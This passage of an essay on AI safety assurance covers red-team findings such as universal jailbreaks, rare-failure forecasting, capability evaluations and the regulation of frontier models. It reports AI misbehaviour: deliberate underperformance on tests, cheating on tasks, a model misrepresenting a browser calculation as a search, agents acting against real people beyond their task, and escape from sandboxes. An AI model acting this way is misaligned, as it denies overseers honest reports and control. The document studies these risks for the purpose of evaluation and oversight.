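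Because red-teamers try to cause failures, their unsuccessful attacks are better evidence of safety than the same number of trouble-free ordinary uses, but nobody can say how much better. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice the expected weight learns something definite about its margin of safety. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software usually has no comparable measure of stress.

For ordinary use, a good remedy is to test on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that most evaluations are weak evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur after release, because they cover too little, don't resemble real use and are easy for a model to recognise as tests. Their method takes recent conversations and replaces the old model's last reply with one written by the new model.

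OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives results from about 1.3 million conversations. The predicted rates of bad behaviour had a median error of a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors could be roughly ten times larger. A forum post, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, adds that for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts, which is much closer to red-teaming, correctly predicted the direction of change in ordinary use 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

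Outsiders can make similar predictions from a public collection of chats. OpenAI found that 95 per cent of predictions made this way came within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

Replaying conversations cannot measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and a behaviour at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. People may also use a new model differently from the old one, but the largest source of error in these studies was that the simulated environment, such as web search, didn't behave like the real one.

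### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A clean test shows only that the model gave an acceptable answer once. Asked again, it may answer differently, and the chance of a harmful answer may be one in a hundred or one in a trillion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the chance of a harmful answer to each tested question to forecast failures in a much larger set of questions.

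1. For each test question, they measure the probability p that the model gives the harmful answer.
2. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten questions with the highest scores.
3. They plot each of these scores against the logarithm of how rare it is among the test questions, and fit a straight line.
4. They extend the line to estimate the highest score in a larger set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same proportion. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 10^−6 probability of getting the harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Extending the line gives exponents of about 2.7 for 10,000 questions and 1.8 for 100,000,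 so the worst of 100,000 questions would get the harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time.

When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 questions from only 900, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and 34 per cent were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Such forecasts are useful but imprecise. If a forecast of 1.7 per cent is accurate only to within a factor of ten, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.17 to 17 per cent.

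The larger sets in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, so a forecast from 1,000 questions to a billion uses would go far beyond the tested range. Both sets of questions also came from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model. The method therefore accounts for the scale of use, but not for new kinds of use or determined adversaries.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They show that this can happen when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about 100.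 If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can help.

They propose training the model itself so that its common scores predict its worst ones. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training data presumably have to include the rare kinds of input, so the method doesn't help with kinds nobody has collected.

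Small samples can also mislead, which is a reason for caution about a line fitted through ten points. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,000 prompts in which adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the pattern of its most toxic outputs considerably. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller. A standard test of statistical fit had not caught the problem.

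Forecasts also need accurate measurements of very small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests in a single attempt, and to 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent.

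An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, these errors alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63 per cent of requests. The low figure for Olmo suggests the judge was more accurate than that, but even a tiny error rate matters with so many attempts. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so the probability measured for one wording may be a poor estimate for another.

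Some researchers sample from a version of the model altered to fail more often, then correct the estimated failure rate for the alteration. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the original's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly.

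*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes how to estimate much lower probabilities by splitting a rare event into stages. Nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, give one in a billion, and a tester can measure each stage separately. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. All these methods measure failures that are already defined, so they don't replace the search for new ones.

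### What red teams have found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the safeguards of models from leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that every system its testers had examined was vulnerable to a "universal jailbreak", an attack that gets past a system's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. AISI also says that its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks revealed dozens of weaknesses.

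The effort needed to break AI systems has risen in some cases. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than 7 hours to break another released six months later. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the figure compares only two systems in one of the best-defended subjects. AISI describes progress as uneven, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic attacks. It found almost no relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

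Later results are mixed as well. AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports testing four leading models under identical conditions. Its testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

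These results refute any claim that the broken safeguards cannot be bypassed. They are weaker evidence about actual harm, because AISI's success criterion doesn't cover whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have got it. Seven hours of expert work may well deter a casual user but would be a small obstacle to a well-funded group.

### When a failed search is informative

The value of a failed search depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if one existed. Suppose an approver initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a system has a serious flaw. A failed search lowers that to about 9 per cent if the testers would find such a flaw 90 per cent of the time, but only to about 44 per cent if they would find it 20 per cent of the time.

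A record of effort helps an approver judge which case is closer. A report that a red team found nothing is almost worthless without the hours, the cost, and the testers' skill and access. It means much more if the same team broke the previous model in seven hours and then spent 200 hours on this one without success. Similarly, FAR.AI's tests broke two models under the same conditions that two others withstood. The tests could clearly find failures, which makes the result for the two that held more convincing. But a new safeguard may block a team's favourite attacks and leave others open, in which case the team's past success makes the system look safer than it is.

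Planting flaws is a more direct way to measure the testers. Someone outside the red team prepares 20 versions of the system, each with one known flaw, and the testers search without knowing what the flaws are. If they find 18, their detection rate is about 90 per cent. If they also find nine real flaws, there are probably about ten in total, which leaves about one unfound. With only 20 planted flaws, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72 per cent. Even if the testers find all 20, they could still be missing up to 15 per cent of flaws, by the rule of three.

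OpenAI's replay study contains something close to such a check. One of OpenAI's models had started using a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and the replay method would have revealed the behaviour before release. This is encouraging, but a method that detects only 5 per cent of faults could still catch one known fault.

Planted faults also have to be as hard to find as real ones. Developers plant the faults they can think of, and testers are likely to think of the same ones, so the measured detection rate will tend to be too high.

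Developers can also use the overlap between the flaws that independent teams find to estimate how many both teams missed, as with the hazard lists at the warfarin service. Hard flaws can make that estimate much too low. Suppose a system has 10 easy flaws that each team always finds, and 10 hard ones that each team finds only 10 per cent of the time. Each team then finds about 11 flaws, about 10 of which the other team also finds. That overlap suggests each team finds ten-elevenths of all flaws, so the estimated total is about 12 when the true number is 20. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in multiple versions of a program, where a difficult input tends to make several versions fail at once, even if the programmers worked independently.

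Teams with different backgrounds, tools and access are less likely to miss the same flaws. But if two teams both find nothing, the developer can't use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws remain, and needs to plant faults to learn whether the teams could have found one.

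## Capability evaluations as limits on what a system could do

Attacks that a red team missed matter less if the system lacks an ability that every attack would need. Suppose an AI agent works in a closed computer network and can leave it only by finding a security flaw that nobody knows about. If the agent cannot find such flaws, it cannot leave, whatever its instructions or goals. This is an inability argument. Every route to the harm requires a step that the system cannot perform, so no policy it could follow leads to the harm.

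The conclusion of a capability evaluation covers every policy the system could follow, so unlike a proof about one policy, it still holds when the system deviates. The analyst also doesn't need a complete map of the routes to harm, only one step that all of them share. In a fault tree, that step sits under an "and" gate just below the accident, so ruling it out rules out the accident.

Evidence about propensity, by contrast, shows only what the agent does under its present policy in conditions like those observed. If the agent has had 10,000 chances to look for a way out and has never tried, that record doesn't show what it could do if someone retrained or tricked it, or if it had been waiting for a better moment.

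Let S(π) be the chance that the system performs the step when it follows policy π. A propensity test estimates S for the policy the system actually follows. An inability argument requires the maximum of S, over every policy the system could follow, to be close to zero. In a capability evaluation, evaluators try to approach that maximum by instructing, equipping and sometimes training the system to do its best. But each test measures S for only one policy, so its result is a lower bound on the maximum. A success proves that the system can perform the step, but a system that fails might still succeed under another policy.

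### Three premises

An inability argument is sound only if three things are true.

1. The step is necessary, so no route to the harm avoids it.
2. The test would have detected the ability if the system had it.
3. The test allows for the help that the system could get from tools and people.

It is easy to misjudge which steps are necessary for failure, even for the tank, because a change that blocks one step can open a new route. In the original model, every overflow ends with a "fill" at level 4 or 5. An engineer might therefore try to rule out overflow by fitting a pump too weak to add water at those levels. But a failed "fill" leaves the water level unchanged, which neither of the controller's original actions did. If the controller keeps requesting "fill" at level 4, two surges in a row now overflow the tank.

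A claim that a capability is necessary for a harm is strongest when it follows from physics or from the definition of the harm. It is much weaker when it rests on the analysts' failure to think of another route, because the lists for reactors and hospitals left out so much.

The system could cause the harm only if at least one premise is false, so the chance that it could is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. Suppose an approver sees a 2 per cent chance that some route avoids the step, a 10 per cent chance that the test missed the ability and a 5 per cent chance that outside help would make up for its absence. The chance that the system could cause the harm is then at most 17 per cent, even if the errors are related. Better tests would help most in this example, because the risk of a missed ability accounts for 10 of the 17 points.

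### Bringing out the full ability

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability, such as unclear instructions, a missing tool, too little time or a refusal. This is called under-elicitation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation tries to avoid it. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software through which the model will use tools, and fixes failures that are not the model's fault. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set and checks whether the model's text allowance was large enough. People also review runs in which the model may have cheated, since cheating would make the score too high.

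Six runs per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but not to show that a model cannot do a particular one. Six failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 39 per cent, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Even a rate of 5 per cent gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one success in 20 tries. If an attacker needs only one success and can tell which attempt worked, the success rate has to be very low before an evaluator can say that the model cannot do the task.

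An evaluator can compensate by making the test easier than the real step. If a model fails even after training on similar problems and being given expert hints and half the solution, the real step is probably well beyond its ability. Bowen and colleagues recommend treating test results as lower limits on what a model can do and keeping a cautious margin.

Capability evaluations assume that the model is trying. A model might underperform deliberately, for instance because it expects its developers to restrict it if it scores well. METR looked for signs of this in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions further increased METR's confidence in the results. This was reasonable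 evidence about GPT-5, but reviewing a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the reasoning that would reveal its underperformance, and the checklist depends on the company answering accurately.

Evaluators can also use training to check for hidden abilities. If a model's score jumps from 5 to 80 per cent after training on ten correct answers, it almost certainly had the ability all along, because ten examples are too few to teach a hard skill. Evaluators can test their own methods too, as red teams can with planted flaws. A colleague trains a copy of the model to answer badly unless the prompt contains a password, and the evaluators try to recover the hidden ability without knowing the password. If they fail, their method is too weak, but success is less informative because an ability that a colleague hid on purpose may be easier to recover than one that a model hides without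 anyone intending it to.

A capability evaluation can still be valid when the model recognises that it is being tested. Students usually try hard in an exam even though they know it is one, and a model's low score is misleading only if the model also has a reason to do badly. In a propensity test, recognition alone casts doubt on the result, because a model may behave well only when it notices that it is being tested.

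Evaluators can't easily measure how often models recognise tests. They can count the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test, but this misses runs in which the model notices and doesn't mention it. The rate also depends on how artificial the test looks and how perceptive the model is, so a low rate for one model is weak evidence of a low rate for its successor.

### Measuring the length of tasks

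METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR times people on its tasks, most of which involve software, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length.

METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and an update in November 2026 found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At the original rate, the horizon grows eightfold in a year. An inability argument therefore needs an expiry date, because even a harmful step that takes a skilled person eight times as long as the best model's horizon would be within reach a year later.

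The horizon is also too short to serve as a limit on what a model can do. Suppose a model's 80 per cent horizon is a quarter as long as its 50 per cent horizon. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, the model still succeeds 20 per cent of the time on tasks four times as long as its 50 per cent horizon, and about 6 per cent of the time on tasks sixteen times as long. METR (2026) warns against assuming that people can delegate every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more. Someone judging danger has to consider tasks longer than the horizon as well, because a 6 per cent success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many times.

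A task's length only partly determines how hard it is. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. To argue that a model cannot perform a particular step, an evaluator therefore has to test that step or something very similar.

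Abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Most of the tasks used to measure the original time horizons took people eight hours or less (METR 2026). Early in 2026 an enlarged set of tasks gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly everything in the set. An argument that a system is unable to do something has to use the upper end of the interval, and a 66-hour horizon rules out much less than a 12-hour one. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

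Adding harder tasks helps, but it changes what the figure measures. METR's (2026) estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days after one such change. Long tasks are also expensive, because timing three people on each of 40 tasks that take 50 hours would require 6,000 hours of skilled work. The tasks might then be too easy for new models within a year.

Some abilities are hard to measure at any task length because no program can score the answers. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such weak judgement could still support an inability argument, but people have to assess each answer, and a series of useless answers doesn't show how far the model is from producing a useful one.

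### A trial of AI help for novices

A model that cannot perform a step alone may still enable a person to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless.

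Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the models' usual filters for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the procedures, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
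| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, AI help made no significant difference. The gap in growing cells fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, although the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. That group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest hindrance and a large benefit.

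The null result is weak evidence because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

The participants may also have got less from the models than they could have. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used the models more did no better. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice may not notice. More practised users, or people using the much stronger models of late 2026, could do better. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

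Even a larger trial with the same result would not support an inability argument, because five people completed the core tasks without any AI. The trial measured how much AI helps the average novice, but an approver must also consider the most able and persistent users. However, making a dangerous virus is much harder than completing these tasks. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

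The amount of help people get also changes from one model to the next. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people tried to make an AI training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluations that measure how much a model helps people therefore have to be repeated for each new model, which is slow when each one is an eight-week laboratory trial.

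### Anthropic's biology threshold

Anthropic's decisions about biological weapons are an example of an inability argument. A model reaches the company's CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, if it could in effect replace rare expert talent. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

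Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on two hard scientific problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and computation, but often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

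Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, and the feasibility scores make that the most likely conclusion. But Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden change in advance.

The doubt is reasonable. If the model mainly lacks expert judgement, an expert user may be able to supply it, and a modest improvement in a later model could matter more than the gradual rise in scores suggests. The participants also had trouble with the product and its tools, which was not necessarily due to the model, so the exercise may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Anthropic could answer part of the criticism by publishing in advance the score that would count as crossing the threshold. Outsiders could then see how close each model came.

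### Ability and refusal together

Bowen and colleagues, who want developers to test both ability and refusal, describe what follows from each combination of results.

| | Usually refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before building a stronger model |
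| Dangerous ability found | May be safe as a controlled online service, if the developer guards against theft and retraining | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

They illustrated this in early 2025 with four models, now long outdated. They had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. To test refusal, they had an AI model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe.

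| Model | Chemistry questions correct | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If a chemistry score above 60 per cent counts as dangerous, GPT-4o is dangerous and refuses too rarely, o1 is dangerous but usually refuses, and the other two models are below the limit and usually refuse. If the limit is 80 per cent, none of the four is dangerous, and only GPT-4o's refusals need work. The result therefore depends on the limit, and the test cannot show where that should be, because answering chemistry questions is not itself a step in making a weapon. With 400 questions, a score of 55 per cent is also uncertain by about 5 points either way, enough to reach the 60 per cent limit. Bowen and colleagues present the figures as an illustration, not a safety assessment.

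They also tested Meta's Llama 3 models, which anyone can download and retrain. Versions retrained to be as helpful as possible refused far less often but kept their scores on the chemistry questions. Retraining could therefore change the models' policy of refusing without removing their ability to answer.

### After a model passes the threshold

Once a model is able to cause a harm, the developer needs a different reason to believe that the harm won't happen. Anthropic has already reached this point with known weapons, since its recent models meet CB-1. Only some of the possible alternative reasons depend on the model following its intended policy.

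| Replacement | Does it still work if the model departs from its policy? |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | No |
| Evidence that the model has good aims | No |
| A separate filter on requests and answers | Yes, unless the model or user can disguise the content |
| Access only for vetted users | Yes against misuse by outsiders, no against the model's own actions |
| A second AI system as a monitor | Only if the monitor follows its own policy |
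| No access to certain tools or networks | Yes, unless the model can break out |
| Checks elsewhere, such as screening orders for DNA | Yes, if every route passes through the check |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The separation is sensible, but it would offer no protection if someone stole the model and ran it without the safeguards.

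Filters also change more often than abilities do. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85 per cent fewer biology requests. The aim was to stop blocking harmless requests, and Anthropic continued to bar work that could be put to harmful use, such as virology and toxicology. The change probably made the model much more useful to biologists, but results from testing the old filter may not apply to the new one. A valid inability argument would not have needed new tests, because loosening a filter does not give a model new abilities.

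If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, users can retrain it and remove its filters. The only safeguards left are those that neither the model nor its users control, such as the screening of DNA orders.

Limits on tools and networks are the closest substitute for the inability argument the developer has lost, because they restrict what the model can do regardless of its policy. But they depend on a new inability claim, that the model cannot get around them. The developer then has to test the model's hacking ability with the same care, including the help it might get from a person inside the company. If a later model passes that threshold too, the developer needs another argument.

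## What each strategy gives the people who must decide

A developer whose model has gained a dangerous ability has to decide whether to keep training it, whether to release it, what uses to allow, and when to withdraw it. Certificates and hazard maps help with each of these decisions in different ways, and different events make each one outdated.

### Continuing to train

A certificate for a model's present policy expires as soon as further training changes the model. A certificate for the training environment is more useful to the approver, for example a proof that no program in it can open an internet connection. Such a proof shows whether anything could get out if the environment works as described, and it holds for every version of the model. It expires when someone adds a tool or a network connection, or finds a security flaw that the world model left out.

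A hazard map shows what this particular model could damage from inside the environment if it tried. It goes out of date as the model's abilities grow. Suppose tests show that a model would have to be twice as capable to escape, and that its capability doubles every four months. After a sixteen-week review, about as long as METR took over one section of Anthropic's August report, the model would need to improve by only about another 6 per cent to escape.

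### Releasing a system

At release, a forward certificate shows whether the installed policy avoids the harm under the stated conditions of use. This is valuable for an autopilot, because airlines mostly keep to them. Many chatbot users don't, so the approver also needs a hazard map showing what a hostile user or a thief could do with the model once its safeguards fail.

The map matters most when nobody can reverse the release. A company that runs its model as an online service can block a new attack soon after discovering it. If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, every route people find later stays open in the copies they have already downloaded. The company then needs an argument, such as an inability argument, that covers every policy the model could follow after retraining.

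The certificate is no longer valid once the model, its instructions or its tools change. The map becomes invalid when someone finds a route to catastrophe that it omits, even if the system hasn't changed.

### Permitting a wider use

If the tank's owners also want it to hold water for a sprinkler system, the certificate against overflow remains valid, but an empty tank becomes an unsafe state too.

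The policy "fill below 2, otherwise drain" keeps the water between levels 1 and 3, so the tank never runs dry while the controller follows it. But a single wrong "drain" at level 1 can empty the tank. The policy "fill below 3, otherwise drain" keeps the water between 2 and 4, so one wrong "drain" won't empty it. The first policy is therefore better at preventing overflows but worse at keeping the sprinklers supplied.

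No policy for this tank tolerates one wrong action of either kind. To tolerate one, a policy would have to keep the water at levels 2 and 3, but at level 2 both "fill" and "drain" can take it out of that range. The owners need a bigger tank or a separate safeguard, and they could not have learned this from a certificate for either policy.

When someone asks to use a system more widely, the approver should check the list of harms before checking the certificate's proof. A new use can add a harm and leave the map out of date, as when a hospital starts using a chatbot built for tutoring. It can also invalidate the certificate by breaking one of its assumptions.

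### Withdrawing a system

After an accident, people often have to decide whether to withdraw a system before they know the cause. If the system had a valid certificate against that harm, at least one of the certificate's assumptions must have been false. For the tank, investigators would check the size of the surges, the gauge and the installed program. A hazard map helps them find other systems that depend on the faulty part and other accidents it could cause.

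Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If someone switches off the tank's controller, nothing drains the water, and three surges take it from level 3 to an overflow. The people in charge therefore need a certificate for the shutdown, like the one for the backup policy "always drain". That certificate does not hold if the drain blocks or the water is already above level 5.

They also need to decide what would justify starting again. In August 2026 AISI, the British institute, reported that AI agents it was testing had acted against real people, beyond the limits of their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring and review how it designs the tests. By 1 October it had made these changes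 and could resume most of its testing. Naming the conditions in advance makes it harder to restart just because people are impatient.

### The two strategies side by side

| | Forward certification | Hazard mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at first, because someone must build a world model and find a proof. Checking the proof is cheap, but a changed policy may need a new one. | A list can take a few hours or several years. An exact map soon becomes impossible to compute as the number of state variables grows. |
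| Coverage | One policy, under every disturbance in the model | Any behaviour that follows a listed route, and nothing on the routes left out |
| Main hidden assumption | The system will follow the policy | The analysts thought of the routes that matter |
| Typical false comfort | "We proved the system safe", when the proof covers only one policy | "We dealt with every hazard", when they dealt with every hazard on the list |
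| Usefulness after an incident | Gives investigators a short list of assumptions to check, but says little about how to limit the damage | Helps them find related dangers. If the accident wasn't on the list, they should suspect other gaps. |

### Aircraft rules

Aircraft engineers use both strategies. They first list the ways each function of the aircraft could fail and grade each failure by its worst effect. They then work forward from the design to show that each failure is rare enough for its grade.

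| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The European regulator, EASA, explains the last figure in its guidance, AMC 25.1309. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that risk equally among them. EASA admits that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft has 300 such failures and each only just meets the limit, the total risk is three times what the regulators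 intended. Whether the rule works therefore depends on how many such failures an aircraft has, and nobody can know that they have all been listed.

A second rule forbids any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely engineers think that failure is. This limits the damage from bad estimates. Under the standard DO-178C, engineers don't assign software a failure rate, because nobody can test a program for a billion hours. Instead, they follow stricter development procedures when a software failure would have worse effects.

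### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators began with a fixed list of accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand. For each one, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, the applicant shows that the plant's intended response keeps conditions within set limits. In the United States, one limit for that pipe break is a temperature of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in the metal around the fuel. The analysts must also assume that one component of the safety systems fails when the plant needs it.

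Analyzing the accidents on a regulator's list is mostly forward reasoning, and it covers only those accidents. The accident at Three Mile Island came from a sequence of events that such lists had left out. Regulators later added risk assessment, which looks for other sequences and estimates how likely they are.

The American regulator's 1998 guide shows how the two strategies can be combined. Suppose an owner wants permission to keep a backup pump out of service for longer repairs. If this raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million, the regulator treats the increase as very small. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total yearly chance of core damage is below about one in 10,000, and will normally refuse a larger increase. Even when the increase is small enough, the plant must still meet the existing rules and keep several independent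 layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the owner must monitor the effects of the change. These conditions protect the public if the estimate turns out to be badly wrong.

AI developers can copy this structure more easily than its numbers, because they have no comparable failure rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that new safety practices for frontier AI often diverge from established risk management and may undermine it. The review also notes the lack of a stable scientific consensus. In aviation, by contrast, engineers can usually agree on what a failure would do before they debate how often it will happen.

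### The European code of practice

European law requires both a list of risks and evidence about each model. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic (large-scale) risks from these models, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

A code of practice sets out one way to do this. Providers may follow it or show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). As artificialintelligenceact.eu presents it, the code's fourth commitment is to set criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to proceed with development, sale or use. It therefore applies before release as well as at release. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* covers four risks: cyber attacks, weapons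 of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

A provider must be able to demonstrate why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, according to the law firm Kennedys in *Transparency, copyright, security*. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and reassess the model's risks at least every 12 months, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Concern about whether the framework is adequate can trigger an earlier review, which matters more than the annual deadline because developers replace their models every few months.

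Providers still make the decision themselves, but the AI Office can challenge it. Since 2 August 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents, test models and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) describes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Martino Lena objects that the code lets providers define what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it made the cautious choice to count refusals as successes. A company that counted them as failures could report a much lower score for an equally capable model.

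Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of the points where developers must make such judgements, and require each provider to explain its choice at every one. This would let officials see when two results are not comparable. They would still have to decide for themselves which choices are acceptable, and the list could have gaps.

### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The definition leaves out harm that builds up gradually. For example, it would not cover a hundred incidents that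 each did $20 million of damage, even though the total would be $2 billion.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers. They must publish a safety framework, publish a report before making a new model available, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. A developer can meet these duties without convincing an official that its model is safe.

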